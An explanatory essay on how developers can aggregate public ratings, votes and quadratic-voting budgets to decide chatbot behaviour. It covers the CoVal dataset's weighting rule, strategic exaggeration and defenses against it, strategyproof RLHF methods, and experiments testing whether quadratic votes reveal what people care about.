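Unlike votes, these ratings show how one person weighs different questions against each other. If a participant rates a legal warning 9 and a neutral tone 3, the developer knows which to keep when a response can't have both. The ratings don't show whether her 9 means the same as another participant's.

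The importance ratings also mix personal stakes with moral views. Participants ranked the responses twice, once by personal preference and once by what would be best for the world, but they rated each criterion only once. A rating of 9 for the legal warning could come from a woman looking for a job or from someone who simply disapproves of the manager.

### The full and core versions

The researchers used language models to remove criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or self-contradictory. That left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, which make up CoVal-full. The average prompt has 15.4 criteria from 16.7 participants. If all six supplied criteria were kept for a typical prompt, about nine of its 15 criteria have only one rating.

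CoVal-core is a shorter version with up to four criteria per prompt. Language models, with human review, reworded every criterion as something a response should do and merged those that repeated an idea. They then selected mutually compatible criteria with the highest average ratings.

This removes conflicts. For the manager's prompt, the full version has positive average ratings both for stating a clear moral objection and for keeping a neutral, non-judgmental tone, while the core version includes neither. The core version asks the chatbot to warn about the law, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women in leadership and avoid encouraging men-only job advertising. A developer who read only the core version wouldn't learn that participants had raised whether to condemn the user. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects participants' dominant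 perspectives.

### What the fourth root does

In the full version, each criterion that a response meets contributes

$$\bar{r} \times n^{1/4}$$

to its score, where $\bar{r}$ is the criterion's mean rating and $n$ is the number of people who rated it. The researchers add up these contributions and divide by the highest score a response could achieve. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria with more raters, but the weight grows slowly. A criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as one with a single rater and the same mean, and it takes 81 raters to count three times as much.

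If 16 people rate a criterion at 4 on average, it contributes 4 × 2 = 8. If one person writes a criterion and rates it 10, it contributes 10 × 1 = 10. A response that can meet only one of these criteria scores higher if it meets the second. It would take 40 people with an average rating of 4 to outweigh that single author.

The result depends on the choice of root:

| Rule for each criterion | 16 people, mean rating 4 | One person, rating 10 |
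|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 4 | 10 |
| Mean × fourth root of raters | 8 | 10 |
| Mean × square root of raters | 16 | 10 |
| Sum of ratings | 64 | 10 |

Any power of $n$ above about 0.33 would put the shared criterion first. Hitzig and colleagues chose the fourth root so that each additional rater would add less weight than the one before, but the square root would achieve this equally well.

The best rule depends on how the other participants would have rated the written-in criterion. If the other 15 had rated it 0, its mean would be 0.625 and its contribution 1.25. The rule instead gives one person's 10 the same weight as an average rating of 5 from all 16 participants, even though people tend to write in the things they care about most.

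On the other hand, one participant may think of something that others would support if they saw it. For example, a person without a doctor might write that the chatbot should explain where to find a free clinic. We can't tell from the ratings whether a criterion like this is a private obsession or something others would support. Showing written-in criteria to later participants, as Polis already does with statements, would let us find out.

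Until then, writing a criterion affects the score much more than rating one. A participant who raises a supplied criterion from 0 to 10 adds 1.25 to its contribution if it has 16 raters. Writing a new criterion and rating it 10 adds eight times as much. If four people separately write the same idea and each rate it 10, they add 40 in total, compared with about 14 if they rate one shared criterion. For example, the full version has several criteria for including evidence from places that have tried universal basic income in response to a prompt on that topic. The core version merges such duplicates.

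The rule works better when everyone rates the same criterion. In the medical example, suppose the sixty supporters rate "decline medical questions and refer the user to a doctor" at 2, and the forty opponents rate it at −6. The mean is −1.2, and multiplying by the fourth root of 100 gives about −3.8. A response that meets the criterion loses points, although a majority supported it. This scale also allows larger differences in strength of preference than the three-step labels do. If supporters rate a criterion 1 and opponents rate it −10, a minority of just over 9% can outweigh the majority, compared with 25% for labels weighted from 1 to 3.

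### How well the scores predict rankings

To test the scores, the researchers recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. Each of these 982 people saw prompts from a set of 140 and ranked three responses to each prompt. One response was the crowd's favorite from the first study. The other two were a language model's rewrites of it, one meant to meet more of the full version's criteria and the other to be more helpful and clear in general.

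Participants preferred the response with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, whichever version of the data produced the score. Disagreement between participants limits how high this figure can go. If they split 60 to 40 on every pair, no single score could predict more than 60% of their preferences. When the researchers compared the scores with the crowd's average ranking for each prompt, 75% of pairs were in the same order for the full version and 76% for the core version. Large differences in score predicted preferences better than small ones.

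The same comparison on the original responses gave only 61% and 58%, even though participants had written their criteria after reading those responses. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of responses aren't directly comparable because the original ones had a wider range of scores, but a wider range should have made prediction easier. The follow-up figures may be higher because the follow-up included a response written to meet the criteria, so it partly tested whether people like responses edited in that way.

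The test doesn't show that the sizes of the ratings are useful for scoring. The core version, which uses ratings to select criteria and then counts them equally, predicted rankings as well as the full version did. The two versions ordered about 90% of pairs the same way.

The crowd's average ranking also leaves out strength of preference. With only two responses, the average ranking is the same as a majority vote, so a score that correctly ranked the medical rule lower would count as a mistake. The validation is good evidence that the criteria capture much of what participants prefer, but it can't show whether the ratings measure how much participants care.

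The researchers call combining ratings into a single score "inherently biased", because any rule for doing so favors some idea of agreement, such as consensus, majority support or the strong preferences of a few. They note that longer lists of criteria tend to produce lower scores, and that giving participants criteria may influence what they ask for. They suggest reporting results under several weightings or separately for subgroups, which can help developers see what people disagree about instead of treating the total as final. They also warn that training a chatbot to maximize the score could produce long answers that meet the criteria only superficially.

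### Different uses of the same scale

Adding up free ratings assumes that people use the numbers in the same way. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, found large differences in how 15 art experts scored Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. One expert gave an extreme score (1 or 5) 10% of the time, and another 81%. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, even though they could consult reference paintings illustrating the score levels throughout.

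Some of the variation may come from the paintings, since each of three panels scored a different set of 50. Fifteen specialists are also weak evidence of how much the public varies. But if experts with shared examples differ this much, participants rating chatbot criteria may well differ too. A person who expresses strong feelings with a 10 has more than three times the influence of someone who expresses the same feelings with a 3.

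Zhao and colleagues found that the experts agreed more when they compared two paintings than when they scored them one at a time. The researchers therefore ordered the paintings mainly by the comparisons, and set the scale using paintings whose scores the experts agreed on. This is a sensible way to measure quality by a shared standard. But in a public consultation, the developer can't use a criterion that everyone rates 8 to set a common scale without assuming that it matters equally to everyone.

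One person's ratings can also change from one occasion to the next. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which a participant rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual method of training an AI on people's judgments.) In the same study, individuals rated the harmfulness of two requests with the same meaning but different wording. Their two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of 281 cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%.

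Such inconsistency doesn't necessarily average out. The more consistent half of the participants rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent participants changed whether the majority judged the request harmful.

Unstable ratings especially affect CoVal's written-in criteria. If a person's rating typically varies by 3 points between occasions, the contribution of a criterion that only they rated also varies by 3 points. With 16 raters whose errors are independent, the contribution varies by only 1.5 points, including the doubling from the fourth root.

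Participants may also understand the same criterion differently from one another. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another, and that checking each person's consistency won't reveal this difference. CoVal's criteria are less open to this problem because many describe a specific behavior, such as giving examples of successful women leaders.

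CoVal's participants also rated how important it was for a chatbot to respond well to each prompt, but the scale had only three levels. They chose the top level, "very important", in half of 18,384 assessments, so the ratings can't be used to tell which of those prompts mattered most.

### What people can gain by exaggerating

When participants can rate each criterion independently, a strong rating on one doesn't reduce their influence on the others. They can therefore exaggerate by rating every criterion they like at 10 and every one they dislike at −10.

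With 16 raters, a person who raises a rating from 4 to 10 moves the mean by 6/16, or about 0.38. Switching from −10 to 10 moves it by 1.25, the most one person can. With 1,000 raters the maximum is 0.02, so one person hardly matters in a large survey in which everybody rates everything. But CoVal had about 17 participants per prompt. Suppose 15 people rate a criterion at −0.5 on average and the sixteenth honestly rates it 2. The mean is −0.34. If the sixteenth says 10 instead, the mean becomes +0.16, and a response that meets the criterion gains points instead of losing them.

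Groups can do the same in larger surveys. In the medical example, the honest ratings add up to −120. Each supporter who says 10 instead of 2 adds 8 to the total, so 16 of the 60 supporters can make it positive. If all 60 do so, the mean rises from −1.2 to 3.6.

If the opponents exaggerate as well, the mean is 2, and the rule wins just as it would in a 60 to 40 vote, because ratings work like votes when everyone exaggerates fully. The result can be worse than a vote if only some people exaggerate, because they gain influence at the expense of people who answer honestly. Suppose 30 people support a rule at 2 and 70 oppose it at −3. The honest mean is −1.5. If the 30 supporters all say 10, the mean becomes +0.9, and the rule wins even though most people oppose it and it lowers average utility.

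None of this shows that CoVal's participants exaggerated, and people in a paid research study have little reason to. A campaign group would have more reason to exaggerate if it knew that the ratings would determine how a widely used chatbot handles abortion or immigration.

### Defenses and what each gives up

A developer can limit the effect of exaggeration after collecting the ratings. The table shows how many of the sixty supporters in the medical example would have to exaggerate for the rule to win under each of several methods, assuming the opponents stay honest.

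| Method | Result with honest ratings | Supporters who must exaggerate | What the method gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.2 | 16 | Nothing, but it has no defense |
| Mean with ratings capped at 6 | −1.2 | 31 | Differences above 6 |
| Mean with ratings capped at 4 | −0.4 | 21 | Differences above 4 |
| Mean after rescaling each person's ratings | −1.2 | 24, or 7 if they rate everything else 0 | Differences in how much people care overall |
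| Median | +2 | None, because the rule already wins | The strength of a minority's preference |

A cap counts any rating beyond a limit as equal to the limit. In this example it works best with a limit of 6, the strongest honest rating. A tighter cap limits each exaggerator more but also weakens the opponents' honest ratings. With a cap of 3, the honest ratings tie. The developer doesn't know the strongest honest rating in advance, and a cap low enough to stop exaggeration on one criterion may underweight people with large stakes in another.

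Rescaling requires several ratings from each person. Suppose everyone rates five criteria, and the developer rescales each person's ratings so that their sizes add up to 20. A supporter's honest ratings are 2 for the medical rule and 8, 6, 2 and 2 for the others, so rescaling leaves them unchanged. If the supporter raises the medical rating to 10, it becomes about 7.1 after rescaling, and the 8 falls to 5.7. Exaggerating one rating therefore reduces the supporter's influence on the other criteria, and quadratic voting and fixed budgets rely on the same principle. But a supporter who cares only about winning on the medical rule can rate everything else 0, which raises the medical rating to 20.

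Rescaling also corrects for people who habitually use large numbers. Like other normalizations, though, it is easier to defend as a way to give people equal influence than as a measurement of the strength of their preferences.

The *median* is the middle rating when all the ratings are in order. If a participant's rating is already above the median, raising it further doesn't change the median. The median still distinguishes a criterion that the typical person rates 8 from one that the typical person rates 2, but its sign depends only on which side has the majority. The forty opponents could rate the medical rule at −6 or −10, and the median would still be 2.

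None of these methods helps when a criterion has only one rater, because that person's rating is both the mean and the median. A developer could add a few imaginary ratings of 0 to every criterion. With four added, the mean for a criterion rated 10 by its author alone falls to 2, while the mean for one that 16 people rated 4 on average falls only to 3.2. However, this also removes most of the weight from an important concern that only one person raised.

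### Training methods that don't reward lying

People still have an incentive to lie when they compare responses instead of rating them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of research on voting and machine learning, notes that annotators can gain by misreporting when a reward model ranks responses by Borda score. In the earlier three-response example, 51 people preferred A, but B won because everyone ranked it above C. If the 51 pretended to prefer C to B, B's Borda score would fall from 74.5% to 49%, and A would win with 51%. In this case the lie raises average utility, but the same tactic could also help a harmful response win.

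A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods for learning from people with different preferences lack this property. In one of its examples, two people judge responses by two features, which we can call brevity and warmth. The first person cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both features, while response B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both people answer honestly, the method picks A, which has the higher total utility. If the first person also pretends to dislike warmth, the two reports about warmth cancel out and B wins. The first person then gains 0.25 in utility and the second loses 0.5.

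Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic participant can make one such method almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that, with $k$ participants and no restrictions on their preferences, any strategyproof method can end up with only $1/k$ of the best achievable average utility. The proof uses a classic result in voting theory that every strategyproof method either follows one fixed person or chooses between two fixed options.

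As a compromise, the researchers then propose a method that estimates how much each participant values each feature, takes the median for each feature and allows for errors in the estimates. It is approximately strategyproof if the developer can adjust the features independently, and the gain from lying shrinks as each person supplies more comparisons. The result approaches the best average utility as more people take part, but only if the median approaches the mean. In the medical example, the median doesn't approach the mean however many people take part, because the sixty mild supporters determine the median.

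Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, avoid exaggeration by using only which response in each pair a person prefers, not how strongly they prefer it. Their method then sets how often the chatbot gives each response, and an extra vote for a response can never make it less frequent. Under the same assumption that utilities are weighted sums of features, nobody can gain by lying. Majority voting has this property, and so does following the choice of a randomly drawn participant, which would apply the medical rule 60% of the time.

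Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary training on pooled comparisons has the same effect as drawing a random participant if people choose without error, everyone is equally likely to judge each pair, and the training questions match those the chatbot receives in use. This is consistent with the Borda example because the developer there used the scores to pick one winner among three responses, whereas here the chatbot varies its choice between two.

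Drawing a random participant can provably deliver an arbitrarily small share of the best achievable average utility. The loss is greatest when a few people care a great deal and almost everyone else has a weak preference the other way, so it falls on minorities with large stakes.

The researchers didn't find this pattern in any of the four real datasets, which cover kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The loss in average utility was limited in all four. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences and differed in strength. These results are encouraging for developers who want to use votes. But the researchers estimated strength from people's choices, so they would have missed the enormous stakes of a participant who chose no more consistently than others.

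Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider maximizing average utility while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. One such minimum requires that nobody be worse off overall than if the chatbot picked between responses at random. A person can still lose on some questions if they gain enough on others. In the data from 2,387 people on chatbot responses, such guarantees removed the worst outcomes but lowered average utility, mostly because a few people's preferences were hard to accommodate without making others worse off.

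A participant can't gain more of this protection by tripling all their ratings, because their gains and losses grow in proportion, but the larger ratings would give them more weight in the average. They could also claim the protection falsely by overstating how much they care about the questions they expect to lose.

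## Quadratic voting

On an unconstrained rating scale, a participant can mark every criterion she likes at 10 and give up nothing. Under *quadratic voting*, expressing a strong preference on one question leaves her less to use on others. Each participant gets a budget of credits to spend on votes for or against a list of proposals. Casting $v$ votes on one proposal costs $v^2$ credits, so two votes cost 4 credits and ten cost 100. The organizer adds up the votes on each proposal, counting votes against as negative, and the proposal passes if the total is above zero.

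With 100 credits and ten proposals, a participant could cast ten votes on one proposal and none on the rest. She could instead cast three votes on each, then use 7 of her remaining 10 credits to add a fourth vote on one.

### Why the cost is squared

The squared cost is meant to make people buy votes in proportion to how much they care. In an example from The Big Questions' *Quadratic Voting* (2018), a vote is worth 2 dollars to one person and 4 dollars to another, so the second person should buy twice as many votes. At a flat price of 3 dollars per vote, the first person would instead buy none and the second might buy a great many.

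A rising price does better, because each person keeps buying until the next fraction of a vote costs more than it is worth to them. If $v$ votes cost $v^2$ dollars in total, someone with $v$ votes buys more at a rate of $2v$ dollars per vote. The first person therefore stops at one vote and the second at two. If the cost were $v^3$, the rate would be $3v^2$, and they would stop at 0.82 and 1.15 votes, which understates the difference between them. Only a squared cost has a rate that rises in proportion to the number of votes.

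The same reasoning shows how to divide a fixed budget of credits. Let $u_k$ be how much a participant cares about question $k$, and $v_k$ the number of votes she casts on it. Suppose that one more vote has the same small chance $p$ of changing the result on every question. She then wants to maximize

$$p\,(u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + \dots + u_Kv_K) \quad \text{while} \quad v_1^2 + v_2^2 + \dots + v_K^2 \le B$$

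where $B$ is her budget. An extra vote on question $k$ is worth $p\,u_k$ to her and costs about $2v_k$ credits. If a credit did more good on one question than on another, she could gain by moving it there. At the best division, then, the ratio of $u_k$ to $v_k$ is the same for every question, and her votes are proportional to her intensities:

$$v_k = \sqrt{B}\;\frac{u_k}{\sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots + u_K^2}}$$

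With 100 credits and intensities of 3 and 4, the formula gives 10 × 3/5 = 6 votes and 10 × 4/5 = 8 votes, which use 36 + 64 = 100 credits. Leaving out $p$, the value of this division is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. If she put all 100 credits on the second question, she would have 10 votes there and the value would be 4 × 10 = 40.

However, splitting the credits evenly gives 49.5, only 1% less than the best division. Participants therefore have good reason not to exaggerate wildly, but almost no reason to work out whether they care slightly more about one question than another.

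### What equal credits assume

A participant with intensities of 30 and 40 also casts 6 and 8 votes. She cares ten times as much about both questions as the participant above, but the formula depends only on the ratio of her intensities. Quadratic voting with equal credits therefore compares people by assuming that everyone's preferences have the same total strength.

Giving everyone equal credits therefore normalizes their intensities. Suppose that the questions are separate yes-or-no decisions and that a person's gains and losses on them add up. If we count every combination of results equally, the variance of her utility is a quarter of the sum of her squared intensities. Equal credits make that sum the same for everyone, so they have the same effect as the equal-variance rule that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favor.

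To see how this works in the medical example, suppose the hundred people also vote on the chatbot's tone. The table gives the total votes on the medical rule when everyone has 100 credits and divides them in the best way, allowing fractions of votes:

| Each supporter's stakes (rule, tone) | Each opponent's stakes (rule, tone) | Votes for the rule | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0 | 0.6 and 0 | 600 | 400 | Passes |
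| 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 268 | 333 | Fails |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 537 | 333 | Passes |
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 1.2 | 268 | 179 | Passes |

The rule lowers average utility by the same amount in every row, but voters reject it only in the second, where supporters care more about tone and spend most of their credits on it. In the first row, nobody has anything else to spend credits on, so the result is the same as in an ordinary majority vote. In the last row, opponents care three times as much as supporters about both questions, but the votes don't reflect this because everyone has the same number of credits.

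The organizer's choice of questions also affects the result. If we add three more health questions to the second row, each worth 0.6 to every opponent and nothing to the supporters, the opponents divide their credits among more questions. They now cast only 190 votes against the medical rule, and it passes with 268 votes.

In *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024) prove that adding an option can't change how two existing options compare, assuming people leave their votes on the existing options unchanged. But with a fixed budget, anyone who has already spent all their credits must take some back to vote on the new option.

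### Buying votes with money

In the original version of quadratic voting, people buy votes with their own money. The organizer splits each person's payment equally among the other participants, and so can't profit from running the vote. A person with stakes of 30 and 40 dollars now buys ten times as many votes as a person with stakes of 3 and 4 dollars. Money provides the common unit that equal credits lack, and someone who doesn't care about the result can keep their money.

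*Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) proves that this version works well in large groups. In the model, a group chooses between two alternatives. Each person's value, meaning what the result is worth to them in money, is drawn independently from the same distribution, which has a lowest and a highest value. People know the distribution and their own value, but not anyone else's. Each person buys the number of votes that maximizes their expected gain minus the cost. To make the mathematics tractable, Lalley and Weyl assume that the result switches gradually from one alternative to the other when the vote is almost tied.

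Lalley and Weyl measure inefficiency on a scale from 0, when the group always chooses the alternative with the higher total value, to 1, when it always chooses the other. They prove that expected inefficiency approaches 0 as the group grows, in every equilibrium where people with the same value buy the same number of votes. In an equilibrium, nobody could do better by buying a different number.

The proof is harder than the simple argument above because votes do not all have the same chance of being decisive. If one side has the higher average value, the result is seldom close, so most people buy very few votes. One person on the losing side can then cheaply buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. In equilibrium, the stronger side buys just enough votes to make this worthwhile only for people at the very end of the distribution of values. The probability that the group contains such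 an extremist is roughly inversely proportional to the group's size. For nearly everyone else, the chances of being decisive are almost equal, so their votes are almost proportional to their values.

Georgescu and colleagues argue that the result also holds for fixed budgets, because people spend less and less in the money version as the group grows, so even a small budget would eventually cover what they want to spend. But people spend so little in the money version because they have other uses for money. Credits are worth nothing after the vote, so a participant who barely cares has no reason to save them. On a single yes-or-no question, everyone with 100 credits casts ten votes, and the majority wins however large the group is. Lalley and Weyl's theorem is therefore no reason for a developer to expect equal credits to maximize average utility.

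### Wealth, collusion and unequal chances

Selling votes gives rich people an advantage because they can buy more of them. The squared price reduces this advantage, since someone who spends 100 times as much gets only ten times the votes, but doesn't eliminate it. In the medical example, the people without a doctor may also have little money. If they would pay at most 12 dollars each to stop the rule and its supporters would pay 20 dollars each to pass it, the rule passes easily.

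Georgescu and colleagues reply that equal credits eliminate the influence of wealth. That is correct, but a developer who uses equal credits gives up money, a common unit that favors the rich, and instead assumes that everyone cares equally in total.

Collusion is a problem for both versions, because several people can together buy a given number of votes on a question for less than one person can. Suppose one participant cares only about the medical rule and another only about tone. Acting alone, each casts ten votes on their own question. If they agree to divide their credits evenly between the two questions, each casts 7.07 votes on each question, for a total of 14.1 votes per question. Four people with four separate interests can double the votes on each question this way.

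According to Georgescu and colleagues, Weyl showed in 2017 that quadratic voting is somewhat robust against certain kinds of collusion. They add that his analysis assumes people join a coalition for the good of the group, whereas selfish people would join only if they didn't lose by it. That condition offers little protection here, since both participants in the example gain. A secret ballot is a better defense, because neither participant could check whether the other had kept the bargain, and either could do better still by accepting the other's 7 votes and spending all their own credits on the question they care about.

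Members of a campaign group who all want the same thing gain nothing from trading votes, because they already divide their credits the same way. The group could still tell them to put all their credits on one question, but they would give up their influence on the others.

Even honest participants will cast distorted votes if they think a vote is more likely to change the result on some questions than on others. Suppose the participant with intensities of 3 and 4 thinks that a vote on the first question is twice as likely to change the result. She will divide her credits as if her intensities were 6 and 4, and cast 8.3 and 5.5 votes. The organizer would then wrongly conclude that the first question matters more to her. Lalley and Weyl found that the chances are nearly equal for different people voting on one question, but their finding doesn't cover one person voting on several. Organizers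 can reduce the problem by hiding the running totals, but participants may still guess which questions will be close.

The calculation also fails when only one of several options can win. Georgescu and colleagues prove that a participant may then gain by giving a compromise more votes than her favorite. Credits she spends on a favorite that has no chance of winning are wasted.

Kaplow and Kominers (2024) object that the main theoretical papers mostly assume that everyone votes and that everyone calculates perfectly. People turn out for reasons that most of the models leave out, and those reasons may also affect how they vote. A developer can reduce the turnout problem by inviting a random sample and paying people to take part. The calculation problem is harder to fix. In a consultation with 1,000 participants, one person's votes will almost never change the result, so participants have little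 reason to work out the best way to divide them. Only experiments can show whether real participants behave like the careful, self-interested ones in the theory.

### Whether credits reveal what people care about

*Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) reports the earliest large test, which used an online panel of registered US voters. Participants gave their views on ten policies, such as background checks for gun buyers and a ban on abortion, and were randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first group (1,095 people) used a seven-point rating scale from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor". The second (1,048) had 100 credits to spend on votes, and the third (1,055) used the rating scale and then the credits.

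People took more care when they voted with credits. On average, they spent 132 seconds on the questions and changed their answers five times, compared with 102 seconds and one change with the rating scale. They also gave fewer extreme answers. In the group that used both methods, 13.1% of people gave the strongest possible rating to at least eight of the ten policies, but only 7.2% cast three or more votes on that many. Having fewer extreme answers is weak evidence that people show their real priorities when they use credits, because a budget forces them to hold back whether or not their views are moderate.

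To check whether the votes were meaningful, the researchers asked which issues people would like more information on so that they could take action. Among people who strongly favored a policy, about 42% said yes under either method. But with quadratic voting, those who cast three votes were less likely to want information than those who cast four or more. The rating scale couldn't show this difference because it put them all in the top category. Ticking a box takes almost no effort, though, so it is weak evidence of what people would really do.

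Two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, used a more demanding check by comparing participants' answers with their donation choices. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *I can show what I really like*, randomly assigned participants to a rating scale or to quadratic voting. Participants in one experiment gave their views on which social causes deserved more government support, and those in the other on what mattered to them when watching a video. According to *In a nutshell* (2022), a summary by the research group, Crowd Dynamics Lab, each participant also entered a lottery for 35 dollars and said how much of the prize they would donate to each cause or aspect of the video. Quadratic votes matched the donations significantly better than ratings did, and medium and large budgets worked better than small ones.

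Dividing a prize among several causes is a budgeting task, so this check may favor a survey that also uses a budget. It also tests how well the votes show one person's priorities, not whether they show that one person cares more than another. In a preliminary third experiment, a budget with a flat price per vote did not do significantly better than a rating scale, and neither did a squared price without a budget. If this result holds up, the squared price matters in practice as well as in theory.

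The best test so far compares quadratic voting with importance ratings as well as with a plain rating scale. For Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, 3,551 people from a panel designed to represent the US population gave their views on ten policies in October 2018. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three methods:

- **Rating scale:** seven answers, from strongly opposing a policy to strongly favoring it.
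- **Rating and importance:** the same scale, followed by a five-point question on how important the issue was to the person. The researchers multiplied the two answers.
- **Quadratic voting:** 100 credits to spend across the ten policies.

The participants then had a chance to act on their views. They could give part of a possible 100-dollar lottery prize to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them could write to senators about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage, and could reward or punish another participant for that person's earlier donations. (The researchers later found that they weren't allowed to pass on the political donations, so the winners kept the full prize, but nobody knew this when choosing.)

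For each method, the researchers measured how much more people did for a cause as their answers moved from one end of the scale to the other. On both donation tasks, this difference was significantly larger for quadratic votes than for ratings. On the four later outcomes, it was at least twice as large for quadratic votes, though the smaller sample made these estimates less certain. Adding the importance question increased the difference by at most 50%, and the increase was never statistically significant. In the later tasks, the researchers couldn't rule out that quadratic voting and importance ratings did equally well.

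These figures may overstate the advantage of quadratic voting. Many people strongly favor a policy on a rating scale, but few cast six or seven votes on it. The top of the quadratic scale therefore contains a smaller and more committed group, which widens the gap between the two ends even if the votes predict each person's behavior no more accurately. Cavaillé and colleagues report that noise increased along with the signal, so the ratio between them stayed fairly stable.

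Another of their results is more useful for a public consultation because it bears on comparisons between people. Nearly everyone strongly favored equal pay for women on the rating scale, so the answers hardly distinguished women from men. With quadratic voting, the more votes people cast for equal pay, the more likely they were to be women. Similarly, people who had young children or planned to have some cast more votes for paid parental leave. The votes therefore contain some information about who has more at stake, even though everyone has the same budget. But this works only if people with a large stake in one question don't have equally large stakes in all the others. Cavaillé and colleagues doubt that two people who each cast three votes necessarily care equally.

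Better data may not change what decision-makers do. *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, by Bassetti, Chen and Dias, describes a pilot in Brisbane in which city councilors received summaries of residents' views based on either ratings or quadratic votes. The councilors' own votes followed residents' views about equally closely, with slopes of 0.71 for ratings and 0.74 for quadratic votes. With only about 25 councilors, the pilot could have detected only a large difference.

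### How hard the method is to use

Providing the extra information takes participants more time and effort. Cavaillé and colleagues found that 6% of people dropped out of the quadratic survey, compared with 1% for the other two methods, but saw no sign that any particular kind of person was more likely to leave. Answering took about as long as with the rating and importance questions, but participants also had to watch a 90-second video. Quarfoot and colleagues found almost no difference in completion rates, but people rated the experience 7.9 out of 10 with credits and 8.5 with the rating scale. Some complained that the number of credits needed for votes kept them from saying how strongly they felt.

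Leftover credits cause errors too. Quarfoot and colleagues noticed that surprisingly few people cast zero votes on a policy, and they suspect that some neutral people bought a single vote just to use up their credits. RadicalxChange, which promotes the method, reports in *Quadratic Voting in New York City* that 80% of voters were satisfied but about 18% didn't spend their whole budget, which may mean that some hadn't understood the system. A participant who leaves credits unspent has less influence than one who spends them all, so equal budgets don't guarantee equal influence.

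Long lists of questions could make all this worse. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Organize, Then Vote*, mention a 2019 vote on 107 bills in the Colorado House and one on 136 proposals at a hackathon in Taiwan. The researchers designed an interface in which people first sort the options into positive, neutral and negative groups and then buy votes. They tested it in a lab with 40 people, ten in each of four groups, against a plain list. The table shows the average mental workload that people reported, on a scale from 0 to 100:

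| Interface | 6 options | 24 options |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 43.2 | 34.6 |
| Sort first, then vote | 35.4 | 42.0 |

The scores varied so much within each group, with a standard deviation of about 18, that differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Oddly, people with the plain list reported less effort for 24 options than for 6. Those who sorted first spent more time on each option and jumped around the list less. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that they thought more carefully, and suggest that people facing a long plain list may have settled for answers that were good enough. If so, low reported effort in a consultation can be a sign that people gave less careful answers.

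### A vote on how a model should behave

One experiment has used quadratic voting to ask the public about AI behavior. For Sharma, Potter and colleagues, in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, presented at a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, 114 US adults used a platform called Inclusive.AI, which runs votes on a blockchain. OpenAI funded the work through a grant program on democratic input to AI. Participants, who all used generative AI already, read a description by GPT-4 of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. They discussed it with a chatbot and then with each other, and voted on four ways to handle political videos in future:

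- keep the current model
- provide more specific facts
- add a way for users to give feedback
- analyze the speakers' emotions

The researchers varied the voting method and the distribution of tokens, which gave four groups of 27 to 30 people. Participants used either quadratic voting, in which 4 tokens gave 2 votes, or weighted voting, in which each token gave one vote. Either all participants in a group had equal numbers of tokens, or 20% of them held 80% of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early adopters. In the unequal groups, each person in that 20% had 16 times as many tokens as each of the others. This gave them 16 times as many votes under weighted voting, but only four times as many under quadratic voting if they divided their tokens in the same way as the others.

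The table shows the average share of their tokens that people put on each option:

| Group | People | Keep current model | More specific facts | User feedback | Speakers' emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 29 | 8.1% | 43.0% | 15.2% | 26.0% |
| Quadratic, unequal tokens | 30 | 11.9% | 32.7% | 21.9% | 30.8% |
| Weighted, equal tokens | 27 | 11.9% | 39.4% | 19.0% | 29.3% |
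| Weighted, unequal tokens | 28 | 14.0% | 40.4% | 18.8% | 24.2% |

The shares in a row add up to between 92% and 100%, perhaps because some people didn't use all their tokens. All four groups ranked the options in the same order, with specific facts first and the current model last. The biggest difference between any two groups is 10 points, between the quadratic groups on specific facts. Individuals varied enough that the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −5 to 25 points. These shares don't support Sharma and colleagues' conclusion that the voting method significantly influenced outcomes.

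The shares are also hard to compare across the two voting methods. Someone who cares twice as much about one option as another should cast twice as many quadratic votes for it, which takes four times as many tokens. So we would expect token shares to differ between the methods even if the people using them had identical preferences. Because the averages count everyone equally, they don't show which option would have won in the groups where a few people held most of the tokens.

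Participants also rated the process on five-point scales. Average ratings of the voting method were 3.89 for quadratic voting with equal tokens, 4.17 for quadratic voting with unequal tokens, and 3.96 and 3.93 for the equal and unequal weighted groups. Participants were generally satisfied with their method, including those in the unequal groups.

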